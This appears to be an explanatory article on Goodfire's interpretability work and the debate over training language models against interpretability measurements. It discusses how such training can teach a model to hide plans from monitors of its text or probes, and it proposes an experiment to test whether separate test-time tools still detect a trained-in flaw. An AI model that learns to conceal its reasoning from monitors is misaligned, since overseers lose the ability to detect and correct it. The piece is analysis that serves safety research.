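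On the forum LessWrong, themanxloiner asked whether the investment was a big deal. One critic replied that a company's whole value now lay in using interpretability to measure misalignment and then training against the measurement. In the same discussion, McGrath said he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue". He also promised that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence.

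The critic asked whether the leading AI companies would be Goodfire's main customers. McGrath thought this very unlikely and called them terrible customers. He said there are so few of them that a deal would have to be enormous, and at that price a company would rather develop the technique itself, which would be easy once Goodfire had shown how it worked. But he didn't rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, and a technique that improved alignment would be worthless if nobody used it on the models that matter. The critic welcomed the answers but still didn't understand where investors expected the profits to come from, and pointed out that a frontier company could buy Goodfire.

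McGrath's condition is more useful than a general promise to be careful, but it doesn't specify what would count as a solution. McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run on every example, so they must use little compute, as sparse autoencoders do. A test before release happens once, so it can use tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model for a long time. McGrath concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information, which would limit how independent they can be.

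The argument resumed in July 2026, when Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a platform for training language models, together with a reproduction of RLFR. People on Twitter accused the company of using the most forbidden technique. By then, some defenders of the research had settled on a narrower rule than Mowshowitz's. Their rule allows training on any measure as long as the developer keeps others that are uncorrelated with it. They also argue that probes are safer to train on than written reasoning. If a penalty teaches a model to keep a plan out of its text, they say, no monitor of the text can find it, but a developer can always train another probe on different data or another layer.

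Whether McGrath's split works then depends on what "uncorrelated" means. Two tools may miss the same flaws from the start, or they may start out missing different flaws and come to miss the same ones once a model is trained against either tool. Comparing their errors on an ordinary model would reveal only the first problem. To test for the second, researchers could give several copies of a model the same known flaw, train some of them against tools that need few resources until those tools no longer detect it, and ask investigators with more resource-intensive tools to find the flaw in every copy. The split would fail if investigators found the flaw less often in the trained copies that still had it than in the untrained ones.
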